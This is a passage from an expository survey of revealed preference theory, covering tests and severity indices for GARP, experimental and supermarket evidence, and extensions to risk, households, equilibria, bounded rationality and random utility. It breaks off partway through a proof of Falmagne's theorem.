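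### How serious is a violation?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a consumer who wastes a penny once fails just like one who wastes half of every budget. Economists have proposed several indices to tell such consumers apart.

*Afriat's efficiency index*, also called the critical cost efficiency index, relaxes the test by counting a purchase as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the consumer spent. The index is the highest e, up to 1, at which GARP holds. An index of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

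The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could gain from the consumer's inconsistency. The trader buys each bundle in a cycle at the prices at which the consumer chose another bundle in the cycle over it, and sells it to the consumer at the prices at which the consumer chose it. The index is the trader's profit as a fraction of spending in the cycle, averaged over all cycles. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's *minimum cost index* is the lowest total cost of removing enough revealed comparisons to break every cycle, divided by total spending. The cost of removing a comparison is the amount the consumer would have saved by buying the rejected bundle. The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another.

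Two cases show how the indices differ. The first is the refutation in which a consumer buys (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2), and could have saved half the money each time by buying the other bundle. In the second, a consumer spends 100 on (100, 0) at prices (1, 0.99) and 100 on (0, 100) at prices (0.5, 1). Buying the other bundle would have saved 1 the first time and 50 the second.

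| Index | Savings of 50% and 50% | Savings of 1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index (1 = consistent) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Money pump index (0 = consistent) | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| Minimum cost index (0 = consistent) | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Houtman-Maks index (1 = consistent) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Afriat's index is almost perfect in the second case because a 1% adjustment is enough to remove the first comparison and break the cycle. The minimum cost index is close to zero for the same reason. The money pump index, however, reflects the 50 that the consumer could have saved. The Houtman-Maks index can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure the amount of money involved.

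The indices also respond differently to the number of mistakes. Suppose the consumer in the first case makes 48 more purchases of 4 each, and these create no new cycles. Afriat's index and the money pump index stay at 0.5, although 49 of the 50 purchases are now consistent with one another. The minimum cost index falls to 0.01. Because the money pump index is an average, adding a second, milder cycle can improve it. It is also hard to compute because there are so many possible cycles, so many researchers check only cycles of two purchases and miss longer ones.

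None of these indices accounts for the power of the test. If the budgets rarely cross, even random choices score well. Some researchers therefore simulate random choices on the same budgets and subtract their average score from the observed score. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compares a language model with people, people's average score on Afriat's index was 0.24 to 0.27 higher than that of random choices in tasks about risk, time, sharing money and food.

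### Evidence from experiments

In a typical experiment, subjects divide money between two accounts and are paid from one of them, chosen at random. The exchange rate for each account changes from round to round, so every round is a new budget. Syngjoo Choi and co-authors used such budgets in 2007 and 2014. In 2014 they drew the largest affordable amount of each good at random and discarded budgets that were small for both goods. In Crawford and Tian's simulations, a version of this design with 25 budgets and 20 goods has an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for prices that vary as in the grocery data.

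Another design makes each new budget pass through the bundle the subject chose before. With ten goods and twenty purchases, it is worse at revealing cycles than independently drawn budgets, with an area of 0.97 against 0.77. An extreme change in relative prices can move the next budget so far in or out that it rarely crosses the others.

Few people pass the exact test over many rounds, because a few slips are enough to fail. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that in an experiment by David Ahn and co-authors, where each subject made 50 choices, only 20 of the 154 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) also found that most subjects failed its exact tests, both in the laboratory and in a panel, so it used indices to measure how severe the violations were.

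Some economists interpret these scores as measures of a general ability to make good decisions. Choi and co-authors proposed in 2014 that this ability helps explain differences in wealth. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether the scores carry over from one setting to another. They had 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China each make 22 choices between two accounts, and compared these choices with the customers' monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. Customers' consistency scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket on all four indices.

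In a second experiment, 302 customers completed tasks about risk, sharing and food, and their scores were moderately correlated across the three, so the scores were not just noise. Supermarket scores were generally only weakly correlated across product categories and periods. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random and depended on factors such as the season, the time of day and discounts. Scores in the experiment depended on practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability. A high score in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence that someone shops consistently.

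### Errors in the data

A consistent consumer may also fail the test because the purchases were recorded inaccurately. Hal Varian's 1985 test allows for this by assuming that each true quantity equals the recorded one times 1 + error, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The economist finds the smallest sum of squared proportional changes to the recorded quantities that would make the purchases satisfy GARP. If the true purchases satisfy GARP, this sum can't exceed the sum of the squared errors, so the economist rejects GARP if it is too large to be plausible for such errors.

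In the refutation from (2, 0) and (0, 2), the smallest changes that remove the violation turn the bundles into (1.2, 0) and (0, just over 2.4). These are changes of −40% and +20%, and their squares sum to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The zeros stay zero under proportional errors, so only two errors matter. The sum of two such squared errors exceeds 5.99σ² only 5% of the time, so the test rejects GARP at the 5% level if σ is below √(0.20/5.99), or about 18%. Economists rarely know σ, so Varian suggested calculating this threshold and asking whether the errors are likely to be smaller. Someone who believes typical errors are around 5% would reject GARP, whereas someone who believes they are around 25% would not.

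Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford developed a related test in 2008. It finds the closest demands that satisfy the revealed preference conditions, giving less weight to quantities measured less precisely. A 2021 test by Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev combines revealed preference conditions with a random utility framework. As Gauthier and colleagues explain, it treats measurement error as the source of randomness.

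Varian showed in 1988 that GARP can't be tested if all prices or all quantities of one good are missing. When the quantities are missing, the economist can always assume that the consumer bought more of the unseen good on each occasion than on the one before. If the increases are large enough, the consumer could never have afforded a later bundle on an earlier occasion, so no cycle is possible. Crawford and De Rock describe a less damaging gap that is common in surveys, where prices are missing only for goods that the consumer didn't buy. GARP can still be rejected in this case, because sometimes no possible values of the missing prices would make the purchases consistent with it.

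## How are other economic models tested from incomplete records?

The method behind Afriat's theorem also works for models that assume more than a stable preference. In the Afriat inequalities, the unknowns are the utility levels uₜ and the marginal utilities of money λₜ, and the purchases fit the model if and only if some values of these unknowns satisfy every inequality. To test another model, an economist writes down what optimal behaviour requires on each occasion, treats whatever the record leaves out as unknown, and checks whether the resulting system has a solution. Depending on the model, the unknowns may be missing prices, a consumer's beliefs about probabilities, or how much of the groceries each household member ate.

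A usable test does not always exist. A theory of this kind claims that some unobserved object exists, such as a utility function, and trying utility functions one at a time cannot refute the claim because there are infinitely many. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, prove that a test exists under a fairly mild condition. If the economist could also see the unobserved objects, the theory would have to consist only of statements about all cases, and a computer would have to be able to list them. An example of such a statement is "for all x, y and z, if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z". When the condition holds, there is an equivalent list of statements about the observed data alone, and a computer can find any violation in finitely many steps. For preference maximization, the strong axiom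 is such a list.

The theorem does not guarantee that the computation is fast. Linear programming solves the system easily if the unknowns enter linearly, but the computation can be much harder if the model contains products of unknowns.

### Testing a few goods at a time

Afriat's theorem assumes that the data cover everything the consumer buys, but most data sets cover only some goods, such as groceries. Economists usually apply GARP to those goods anyway. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) explains that this makes sense only if the consumer's preferences are *weakly separable*. Overall utility then has the form H(U(x), y), where x is the bundle of recorded goods, y is everything else and H increases with U. The consumer's ranking of bundles of recorded goods does not depend on y, so the chosen x must be the best such bundle that costs no more. This holds even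 if other prices or the consumer's wealth change between purchases.

If preferences are not weakly separable, a consistent consumer can violate GARP on the recorded goods. Suppose a consumer buys (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 4). At the first prices, (0, 2) would have cost 2, less than the 5 spent. At the second prices, (2, 1) would have cost 6, less than the 8 spent, so GARP fails. Suppose also that the consumer had 10 to spend each time and used the rest to buy an unrecorded good with a price of 1. The complete bundles are (2, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 2). At the second prices, (2, 1, 5) would have cost 11, more than the 10 available. The three-good purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some increasing, concave utility function rationalizes them.

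An economist who records all the goods can test weak separability itself. Varian gave the conditions in 1983. One set of Afriat inequalities applies to the goods in the group, with utility levels vₜ and marginal utilities of money μₜ:

vₛ ≤ vₜ + μₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

A second set applies to the whole bundle. It treats vₜ as the quantity of a single good whose price is 1/μₜ:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ [ qᵗ·(yˢ − yᵗ) + (vₛ − vₜ)/μₜ ],

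where q stands for the prices of the goods outside the group. The last term multiplies and divides unknowns, so linear programming can't solve the system directly. Dziewulski and colleagues mention a 2015 method by Cherchye and co-authors that turns Varian's test into an integer programming problem, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

### Comparing prices instead of bundles

Deb and colleagues also propose a test for a subset of goods that does not assume weak separability. It uses the consumer's preferences over prices rather than over bundles. If a shopper's groceries would have cost less at another shop's prices, the shopper would have been better off there, because the same groceries would have left more money for other things. Prices q are therefore revealed preferred to prices p if the bundle bought at p would have cost no more at q, and strictly so if it would have cost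 less. The *generalized axiom of price preference* rules out cycles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict.

Suppose a consumer buys (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). The bundle (4, 0) cost 8 and would have cost only 4 at prices (1, 2), so the consumer was better off at prices (1, 2). But (0, 1) cost 2 and would have cost only 1 at prices (2, 1), so the consumer was better off at prices (2, 1). These purchases violate the price axiom. They satisfy GARP, because the consumer spent only 2 when buying (0, 1), and (4, 0) would have cost 4 at those prices. The consumer with the unrecorded third good violates GARP but satisfies the price axiom.

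A finite list of purchases satisfies the price axiom if and only if some function U(x, −e) explains it, where e is spending on the recorded goods and U falls as e rises. The consumer chooses x to maximize U(x, −p·x), with no fixed budget for these goods. To prove that the axiom is sufficient, Deb and colleagues add an outside good with price 1 and assume that the consumer spent M − p·x on it, where M is larger than spending on the recorded goods on any occasion. The enlarged bundle bought at prices p is then revealed preferred to the one bought at prices q exactly when p is revealed preferred to q. The price axiom is therefore equivalent to GARP for the enlarged bundles, and Afriat's theorem provides the utility function, which can again be continuous and concave.

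The price axiom is also equivalent to GARP on the recorded goods after all purchases are scaled to cost the same. Scaling (4, 0) and (0, 1) to cost 4 each gives (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2), which is the same two-purchase refutation as before.

GARP depends only on relative prices within the group, so general inflation does not affect it. The price axiom compares amounts of money, so it assumes that the consumer's wealth and the prices of other goods are stable, or that the economist has adjusted the recorded prices for changes in them. With these assumptions, it also shows whether a price change made the consumer better off.

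Deb and colleagues tested both axioms on 2,488 households in 177 Mexican villages. The villages took part in Progresa, a cash transfer programme, but the households were not eligible for the money during the periods studied. The data covered their purchases of rice, kidney beans and sugar in two to five survey rounds between 1998 and 2003. Shops charged less per unit for larger quantities, so they estimated a price schedule for each good in each village and round, and used a version of the axiom for such schedules.

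| Result | Households | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the price axiom | 2,061 | 83% |
| Satisfied GARP | 2,375 | 95% |
| Satisfied both | 1,983 | 80% |
| Satisfied neither | 35 | 1% |

Most violations of the price axiom were small. Of the households, 1,394 had only two or three observations, which gives either test few chances to find a cycle, so the higher pass rate for GARP is not evidence that weak separability is the better assumption. Among households that satisfied the price axiom, 91% revealed a preference for the prices of March 1999 over those of October 1998. For the median household, the improvement was worth at least 3.27, compared with median spending of 27.48 on the three goods. A version of the model for whole populations was broadly consistent with British and Canadian household surveys.

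### Prices that nobody recorded

Scanner data usually contain the price of a product only on days when the consumer bought it. Crawford and Polisson describe a typical British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days, which left 98.4% of the prices missing. They treat each missing price as an unknown in the Afriat inequalities. A missing price appears only multiplied by λₜ, so the economist can replace λₜ times the price with one new unknown, which keeps the system linear. The method works whether the consumer skipped a product because it was too expensive or because the shop had run out.

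One of their examples shows how data can refute utility maximization even when some prices are missing. A consumer buys (5, 2, 0) when the first two goods are priced at 5 and 4, and (2, 5, 0) when both are priced at 4. The price of the third good is missing both times. At the first prices, (5, 2, 0) costs 33 and (2, 5, 0) would cost 30. At the second, each bundle costs 28. These choices violate GARP whatever the price of the third good, because neither bundle contains any of it.

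### Payoffs with known probabilities

In many experiments on risk, the subject buys an amount of money xₛ to receive in each state s, at a price pₛ per unit. GARP tests whether the subject's choices fit some stable preference over these payoff bundles. Expected utility theory also requires the subject to value money with the same function u in every state and to maximize Σ πₛu(xₛ), where πₛ is the probability of state s.

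At the maximum, πₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ, so the marginal utility of the payoff in each state is proportional to pₛ/πₛ, the price per unit of probability. If the subject is risk-averse, u is concave and marginal utility falls as the payoff rises. On a single occasion, the price per unit of probability must therefore be no higher for the larger of two payoffs than for the smaller. Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava, building on Varian's work, characterized the risk-averse case in 1986. When the probabilities are known, the corresponding Afriat inequalities are linear in the unknowns, which are one utility level for each payoff in the data and one λ for each occasion.

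There is also an axiom without unknowns, which Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, attributes to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*. The economist lists pairs of payoffs from any occasions and states, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Each occasion must come first as often as it comes second, so that the λ's cancel. For each pair, the economist divides the larger payoff's price per unit of probability by the smaller payoff's. Under expected utility with risk aversion, the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every such list.

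Suppose there are two equally likely states. A subject with 13 to spend buys (5, 1) at prices (2, 3) and (4, 3) at prices (1, 3). Both times, the larger payoff is in the cheaper state. GARP holds, because (4, 3) would have cost 17 when the subject bought (5, 1). But expected utility with risk aversion requires

u′(5)/u′(1) = 2/3 and u′(4)/u′(3) = 1/3.

Since u′ never rises, u′(5) is at most u′(4) and u′(1) is at least u′(3), so the ratio on the left can't exceed the one on the right, which is a contradiction. In terms of the axiom, the pairs are (5, 4) and (3, 1), and the product of the price ratios is 2/1 × 3/3 = 2.

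Kubler and colleagues also consider complete observation, where the economist knows how demand varies with prices, income and probabilities. Conditions on the Slutsky matrix are then necessary and sufficient for expected utility.

Assuming a concave utility function adds no restriction in Afriat's theorem, but it does here, because u has to be concave in the payoff within every state. In 2020, Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou developed a test that does not assume risk aversion. It considers only zero and the payoffs that occur in the data. The economist looks for utility levels that increase with the payoff and make each purchase at least as good as every affordable combination of these payoffs. The purchase must also be strictly better than any combination that would have cost less.

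In the example, the payoffs are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the utility of each can be set equal to its amount. The subject's choice of (5, 1) then gives a total of 6, while every other affordable combination of these payoffs gives at most 5. The choice of (4, 3) gives 7, while the others give at most 6. Both purchases are therefore consistent with expected utility if u rises steeply just before each of these amounts and hardly at all in between. They are inconsistent only with the combination of expected utility and risk aversion.

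### Payoffs with unknown probabilities

Outside the laboratory, people have to form their own beliefs about how likely the states are. Under *subjective* expected utility, the economist treats the probabilities as further unknowns. The condition πₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ then multiplies unknowns on the left, but taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln πₛ + ln u′(xₛ) = ln λ + ln pₛ.

The logarithms of the unknowns enter linearly, and risk aversion requires only that ln u′ not increase with the payoff. Echenique and Kota Saito characterized this model in 2015. Their axiom is like the one for known probabilities, but it uses the prices themselves and requires each state to appear equally often in first and second place, so that the probabilities cancel too. The list (5, 4) and (3, 1) meets this requirement because 5 and 4 are both payoffs in state 1, and 3 and 1 in state 2. The purchases are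 therefore inconsistent with risk-averse subjective expected utility, whatever the beliefs about the two states.

The missing probabilities make the test weaker, because a single purchase can refute the model only if the probabilities are known. For example, buying more of the payoff in the more expensive of two equally likely states would refute it. If the probabilities are unknown, the subject might believe that they are proportional to the prices and care only about the average payoff, and would then be indifferent among all ways of spending the money.

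Several purchases can refute even weaker theories. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, describe a pattern that satisfies GARP but violates first-order stochastic dominance for every possible belief. There are three states. State 2 has a probability of 1/3, and the subject knows only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up to 2/3. With numbers that fit the pattern, the subject makes these purchases:

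| Prices | Payoffs bought | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | 11 | 13 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | 11 | 13 |

The subject could not afford either bundle when buying the other, so GARP holds. Now suppose the subject believes that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2. At prices (1, 2, 3), the bundle (3, 2, 1) would have cost 10, one less than the chosen bundle (2, 3, 1). It swaps the payoffs in states 1 and 2, so the larger one falls in a state at least as likely. The subject could then have used the leftover unit of money to buy something strictly better than (2, 3, 1). The subject must therefore believe that state 1 is less likely than state 2, with a probability below 1/3. At prices (3, 2, 1), the same argument shows that state 3 must also have a probability below 1/3. But the two probabilities add up to 2/3, so no single belief fits both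 purchases.

A utility function still exists, and Afriat's formula gives one. Up to a constant, it is the lower of the bundle's two costs:

U(x) = min{ x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ }.

Dividing U by 6 gives an expected payoff in which state 2 has a probability of 1/3, the worse of the other two states has 1/2, and the better one has 1/6. This describes someone who thinks the probability of state 1 could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2 and judges each bundle by the least favourable of these probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this model, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. It can explain the dislike of unknown probabilities that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

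Dembo and colleagues applied such tests to data from the experiment by Ahn and co-authors, in which few subjects satisfied GARP exactly. No subject exactly satisfied stochastic dominance with the three states equally likely, so none exactly satisfied expected utility with those beliefs. The researchers therefore calculated a version of Afriat's efficiency index for each model.

| Model | Subjects with an index above 0.9 |
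|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Maxmin expected utility and related models | 39.6% |
| Stochastic dominance with equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| Stochastic dominance given only what subjects knew | 68.2% |

Allowing unequal beliefs did not improve the fit much. Expected utility fitted the choices about equally well in a matching experiment with three known probabilities of 1/3, but other models could improve on its fit more when the probabilities were unknown.

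### Households whose members want different things

Surveys often record what a household buys but not who consumes it. A household can violate GARP even if each member's preferences are stable, because the members' influence on its decisions may change. In the *collective model* of Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori, each member has their own preferences and the household chooses efficiently, meaning that it could not make one member better off without making another worse off. If each good is consumed privately and utility is concave, an efficient household acts as if its members divided the money and each spent their share on what they liked best.

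Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen characterized the choices that fit the collective model of household consumption in papers from 2007 and 2010. When all goods are consumed privately, the economist doesn't observe each member's share of every purchase. The record fits the model if there is a way to divide each bundle among the members so that every member's part satisfies GARP. Each member's Afriat inequalities multiply λₜ by these unknown quantities, so they are no longer linear.

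Two purchases can never refute the model for a household of two, because one member could have received everything on the first occasion and the other everything on the second, in which case neither has contradicted themselves. Three purchases can refute it. This happens, for example, if a different one of three goods costs 5 on each occasion while the other two cost 1 each, and the household buys one unit of the good that costs 5 each time.

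On each of the three occasions, at least one of the two members spent 2.5 or more. That member could have bought everything the household bought on either of the other occasions, which would have cost only 1. One member must therefore have spent at least 2.5 on two occasions. On each of those two, this member strictly preferred their own share of the purchase to everything the household bought on the other, and so to their own share of that purchase. These two preferences contradict each other, so no division of the goods makes both members consistent.

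The argument also works for goods that the members use together, such as heating. Efficiency then requires their valuations of an extra unit to add up to its price, and in the argument these valuations replace the amounts they spent. But a household of three could have made the same purchases, with each member receiving one purchase.

### Markets in equilibrium

An economist may see prices and incomes without seeing what anyone consumed. In a *competitive equilibrium*, every consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and the amount bought of each good equals the amount available. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin asked in 1996 which combinations of prices, incomes and endowments (the goods that people own before they trade) could arise in equilibrium if consumers have stable preferences. The consumers' bundles are unknown, but each must cost exactly that consumer's income, the bundles in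 each observation must add up to the total endowment, and each consumer's bundles across observations must satisfy GARP.

The inequalities again contain products of unknowns. Brown and Matzkin used the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which guarantees that the unknowns can be eliminated from any finite system of polynomial inequalities. The remaining conditions involve only the observed numbers, and they may be impossible to satisfy or may always hold. An example shows that the equilibrium conditions can fail.

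Suppose that Anna, one of the consumers in a market with two goods, has an income of 4 on two occasions.

- At prices (2, 1), there are 6 units of good 1 in the economy and 1 unit of good 2.
- At prices (1, 2), there is 1 unit of good 1 and there are 6 units of good 2.

At prices (2, 1), Anna bought at most 1 unit of good 2, because only 1 unit was available. She therefore spent at least 3 on good 1, and her bundle was somewhere between (1.5, 1) and (2, 0). At prices (1, 2), this bundle would have cost at most 3.5, which is less than the 4 she spent there. By the same argument, her bundle at prices (1, 2) was somewhere between (1, 1.5) and (0, 2), and would have cost at most 3.5 at prices (2, 1), where she also spent 4. Whatever Anna bought, each bundle was strictly revealed preferred to the other. No economy in which Anna has a stable, locally nonsatiated preference could have had these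 equilibria, regardless of the number of other consumers or their preferences.

The test depends on observing incomes. Without them, Anna could have consumed nine-tenths of each good at prices (2, 1) and one-tenth at prices (1, 2), with a second consumer getting the rest, and both would satisfy GARP.

### When fitting the observed choices is not enough

In all of these models, people maximize something. A preference or utility function that explains the observed choices normally also determines what the person would choose from menus or budgets they never faced. This may not be true in models of *bounded rationality*, where people choose systematically but do not simply maximize a preference over all the options. For such models, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) show in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that applying a model's conditions only to the observed menus can make choices appear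 to fit the model when they do not. They define observed choices as consistent with a model if they are part of a *complete* set of choices, one from every possible menu, that the model could produce.

In a simple example, a person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Suppose the model says that people always pick an option that no other option in the menu beats. It explains all three choices if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But then every option in {a, b, c} is beaten by another, so the model gives no choice from that menu. Someone who always follows the model could not have made the three observed choices. Checking an axiom only on the observed menus can lead to the same mistake. The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The three choices satisfy this axiom because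 none of the observed menus contains another, but any choice from {a, b, c} would violate it.

A less obvious case concerns *limited attention*, a 2012 model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and co-authors. The person picks their favourite among the options they notice, and removing an option they did not notice doesn't change which others they notice. de Clippel and Rozen consider these choices:

| Menu | Choice |
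|---|---|
| {a, e} | e |
| {e, f} | f |
| {a, b, d} | d |
| {a, d, e} | a |
| {b, d, e} | b |
| {b, e, f} | e |

The choices would have passed an earlier test that looked only at these six menus, but they don't fit the model. The reason involves the menu {b, d}, which the person never faced.

1. Removing d from {a, d, e} changes the choice from a to e, so the person must have noticed d. They chose a, so they prefer a to d.
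2. Since the person chose d from {a, b, d} but prefers a, they did not notice a there. Removing a would therefore change nothing, and they would choose d from {b, d}.
3. Removing b from {b, e, f} changes the choice from e to f, so the person noticed b and prefers e to b.
4. Since the person chose b from {b, d, e} but prefers e, they did not notice e there. They would therefore choose b from {b, d}.

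The person can't choose both, so no complete set of choices under limited attention contains these six.

To test such models correctly, de Clippel and Rozen work out what restrictions the observed choices place on an unknown ranking and check whether any ranking without cycles satisfies them all. Under utility maximization, each choice reveals which options are worse than the chosen one. Under other models, a choice may reveal only that at least one of several options ranks above another.

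Suppose, for example, that a diner rules out every dish that is worse than another dish on the menu, according to a preference that may leave some dishes unranked, and then orders the cheapest one left. From cheapest to most expensive, the dishes are a, b, d, e, f and g. The diner orders a from {a, g}, b from {b, f} and d from {d, e}, but e from {a, b, d, e}, f from {a, b, d, f} and g from {a, b, d, g}. Since the diner passed over a for the more expensive g in the last menu, another dish there must be better than a. It can't be g, because the diner ordered a from {a, g}, so it is b or d. By the same reasoning, the choice of f implies that a or d is better than b, and the choice of e implies that a or b is better than d. Each of a, b and d is therefore worse than another of the three, so the diner would rule out every dish in {a, b, d} and have nothing to order.

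For some models, including this one, an economist can check the requirements about as easily as those of the strong axiom, by looking for a dish that could be the best, then the next best, and so on. For limited attention, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every data set. Complete data would avoid the difficulty, but with ten options it would require a choice from each of the 1,013 menus of two or more. Often a few additional menus are enough. Under limited attention, the simple method works if, whenever the choices from two menus violate WARP, the record also includes the choice from the menu of options the two share.

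## What can be tested when choice frequencies are known for every menu?

Choices from the same menu often vary, both between people and when one person chooses repeatedly. Theories of *stochastic choice* therefore describe behaviour by the probability P(x, A) that someone chooses the alternative x from the menu A. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, distinguishes two readings of these probabilities, which share the same mathematics. On the population reading, P(x, A) is the share of a large population that chooses x from A, and tastes differ from person to person. On the individual reading, it is the probability that one person chooses x from A, and that person's preference changes with circumstances the economist does not see.

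Complete observation here means knowing the exact choice probabilities for every menu that can be formed from a finite set X of alternatives. Experimenters can come close to this. In a 2020 experiment, McCausland and co-authors collected choice frequencies from every subset of their alternatives to test random utility. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) use these data in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*.

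### Random utility

Block and Marschak (1959) introduced the random utility model in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. A ranking lists all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties, so abc means that a is better than b and b is better than c. The model gives each ranking a probability, and P(x, A) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in A. Treating each alternative's utility as a random number gives an equivalent model if ties have probability zero.

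The distribution over rankings must be the same for every menu, which corresponds to a stable preference in the deterministic theory. If each menu could have its own distribution, the model could produce any choice frequencies, so it could not be tested.

One consequence of random utility is *regularity*, which means that adding alternatives to a menu never makes people choose an existing one more often. This holds because any ranking that puts x at the top of the larger menu also puts it at the top of the smaller one. If one person always makes the same choice from the same menu, every probability is 0 or 1, and regularity becomes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the choice from every menu is known, that condition guarantees that some ranking explains the choices. For probabilities between 0 and 1, regularity is still necessary for random utility, but it is not sufficient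 when there are four or more alternatives.

### The Block-Marschak polynomials

Suppose a ranking places x above everything else in A. Let B be the menu that contains x and everything below x in that ranking. Then B contains all of A, x is the best alternative in B, and everything outside B ranks above x. Each ranking has only one such B. If q(x, B) is the probability of drawing a ranking in which x is best in B and everything outside B is better than x, then

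P(x, A) = Σ q(x, B), summed over all menus B that contain A.

An economist can solve these equations for q, starting with the full menu, where q(x, X) = P(x, X). If only y is missing from A, then q(x, A) = P(x, A) − P(x, X), which is the share of people who would choose y from the full menu but would choose x if y were unavailable. In general,

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B), again summed over all menus B that contain A,

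where |A| is the number of alternatives in A. These alternating sums are the *Block-Marschak polynomials*. The economist can calculate them from the frequencies without knowing the rankings, but needs the frequencies from every menu that contains A.

If the frequencies come from a random utility model, each Block-Marschak polynomial is a probability and cannot be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is also sufficient, so choice probabilities that add up to one in every menu come from a random utility model if and only if all the polynomials are nonnegative. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, recount that Block and Marschak had shown the condition to be necessary for menus of two, and that Falmagne extended it to all menus. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik independently proved the same theorem in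 1986.

With four alternatives, the following frequencies satisfy regularity but fail Falmagne's test. People choose each alternative 25% of the time from the full menu. From {a, b, c} and from {a, b, d}, they choose a 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. They choose evenly from all other menus. Then

q(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

If the frequencies are shares of a population, 40% of people choose a from {a, b, c} and 40% choose it from {a, b, d}. The 25% who choose a from the full menu are the people in both groups, so 55% are in at least one group. Everyone in either group prefers a to b, yet only 50% choose a from {a, b}.

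With n alternatives there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ polynomials, or 32 for four alternatives and 5,120 for ten. A few of the inequalities are redundant. Slutsky symmetry consists of equations, but these inequalities can all hold strictly, so a small error in the measured frequencies need not make a population that fits the model fail the test.

### Three alternatives

Suppose people choose a, b and c one-third of the time each from the full menu, and from the pairs they choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 2/3. If one person always made these pairwise choices, they would form a cycle and refute preference maximization, but random utility can explain the frequencies. The table gives the polynomials for these frequencies and for a second case in which the pairwise probabilities are 0.7 instead of 2/3. It omits polynomials that have the same values by symmetry.

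| Polynomial | Formula | Pairs at 2/3 | Pairs at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(a, {a, b, c}) | P(a, {a, b, c}) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| q(a, {a, b}), winner of the pair | P(a, {a, b}) − P(a, {a, b, c}) | 1/3 | 0.367 |
| q(b, {a, b}), loser of the pair | P(b, {a, b}) − P(b, {a, b, c}) | 0 | −0.033 |
| q(a, {a}) | 1 − P(a, {a, b}) − P(a, {a, c}) + P(a, {a, b, c}) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first case no polynomial is negative, so a random utility model exists. With three alternatives, the polynomials for the pairs give the probabilities of the rankings. For example, q(a, {a, b}) = 1/3 is the probability that c is above a and a is above b, which is the ranking cab. Similarly, abc and bca have probability 1/3 each, and the other three rankings have probability zero. Of the three rankings with positive probability, two place a above b, two place b above c, and two place c above a, which reproduces the frequencies.

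In the second case, the polynomial for the less often chosen option in each pair is 0.3 − 1/3, which is negative, so random utility fails. Under random utility, the third of the population that chooses b from the full menu would also choose b from {a, b}, but only 30% of the population does. Random utility would fail whatever the frequencies from the full menu were, because a ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a". The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1.

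Observed frequencies come from samples, so a slightly negative polynomial does not always refute the model. If 100 different people chose from each menu, the difference between the two measured shares in the last example would have a standard error of about 0.066, twice the size of the violation.

### Why nonnegative polynomials are enough

Samuel Fiorini's *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (2004) gives a shorter proof of Falmagne's theorem by treating the polynomials as amounts flowing through a network. Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) calls this network the probability flow diagram. Its nodes are all the subsets of X, including the empty set. For each alternative x in a menu A, an arrow from A to A without x carries the amount q(x, A).

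Each ranking corresponds to a path from the full menu to the empty set that removes alternatives one at a time, from best to worst. The ranking abc is the path {a, b, c} → {b, c} → {c} → ∅.

1. One unit leaves the full menu, and at every other menu except the empty one, inflow equals outflow. To see this for a menu A, write out the polynomials on the arrows leaving A and subtract those on the arrows entering it. Each menu B that contains A then contributes the sum of all the choice probabilities in B, with a plus sign if B has an even number of alternatives more than A and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Each sum is 1, and there are as many plus signs as minus signs, so the total is zero.
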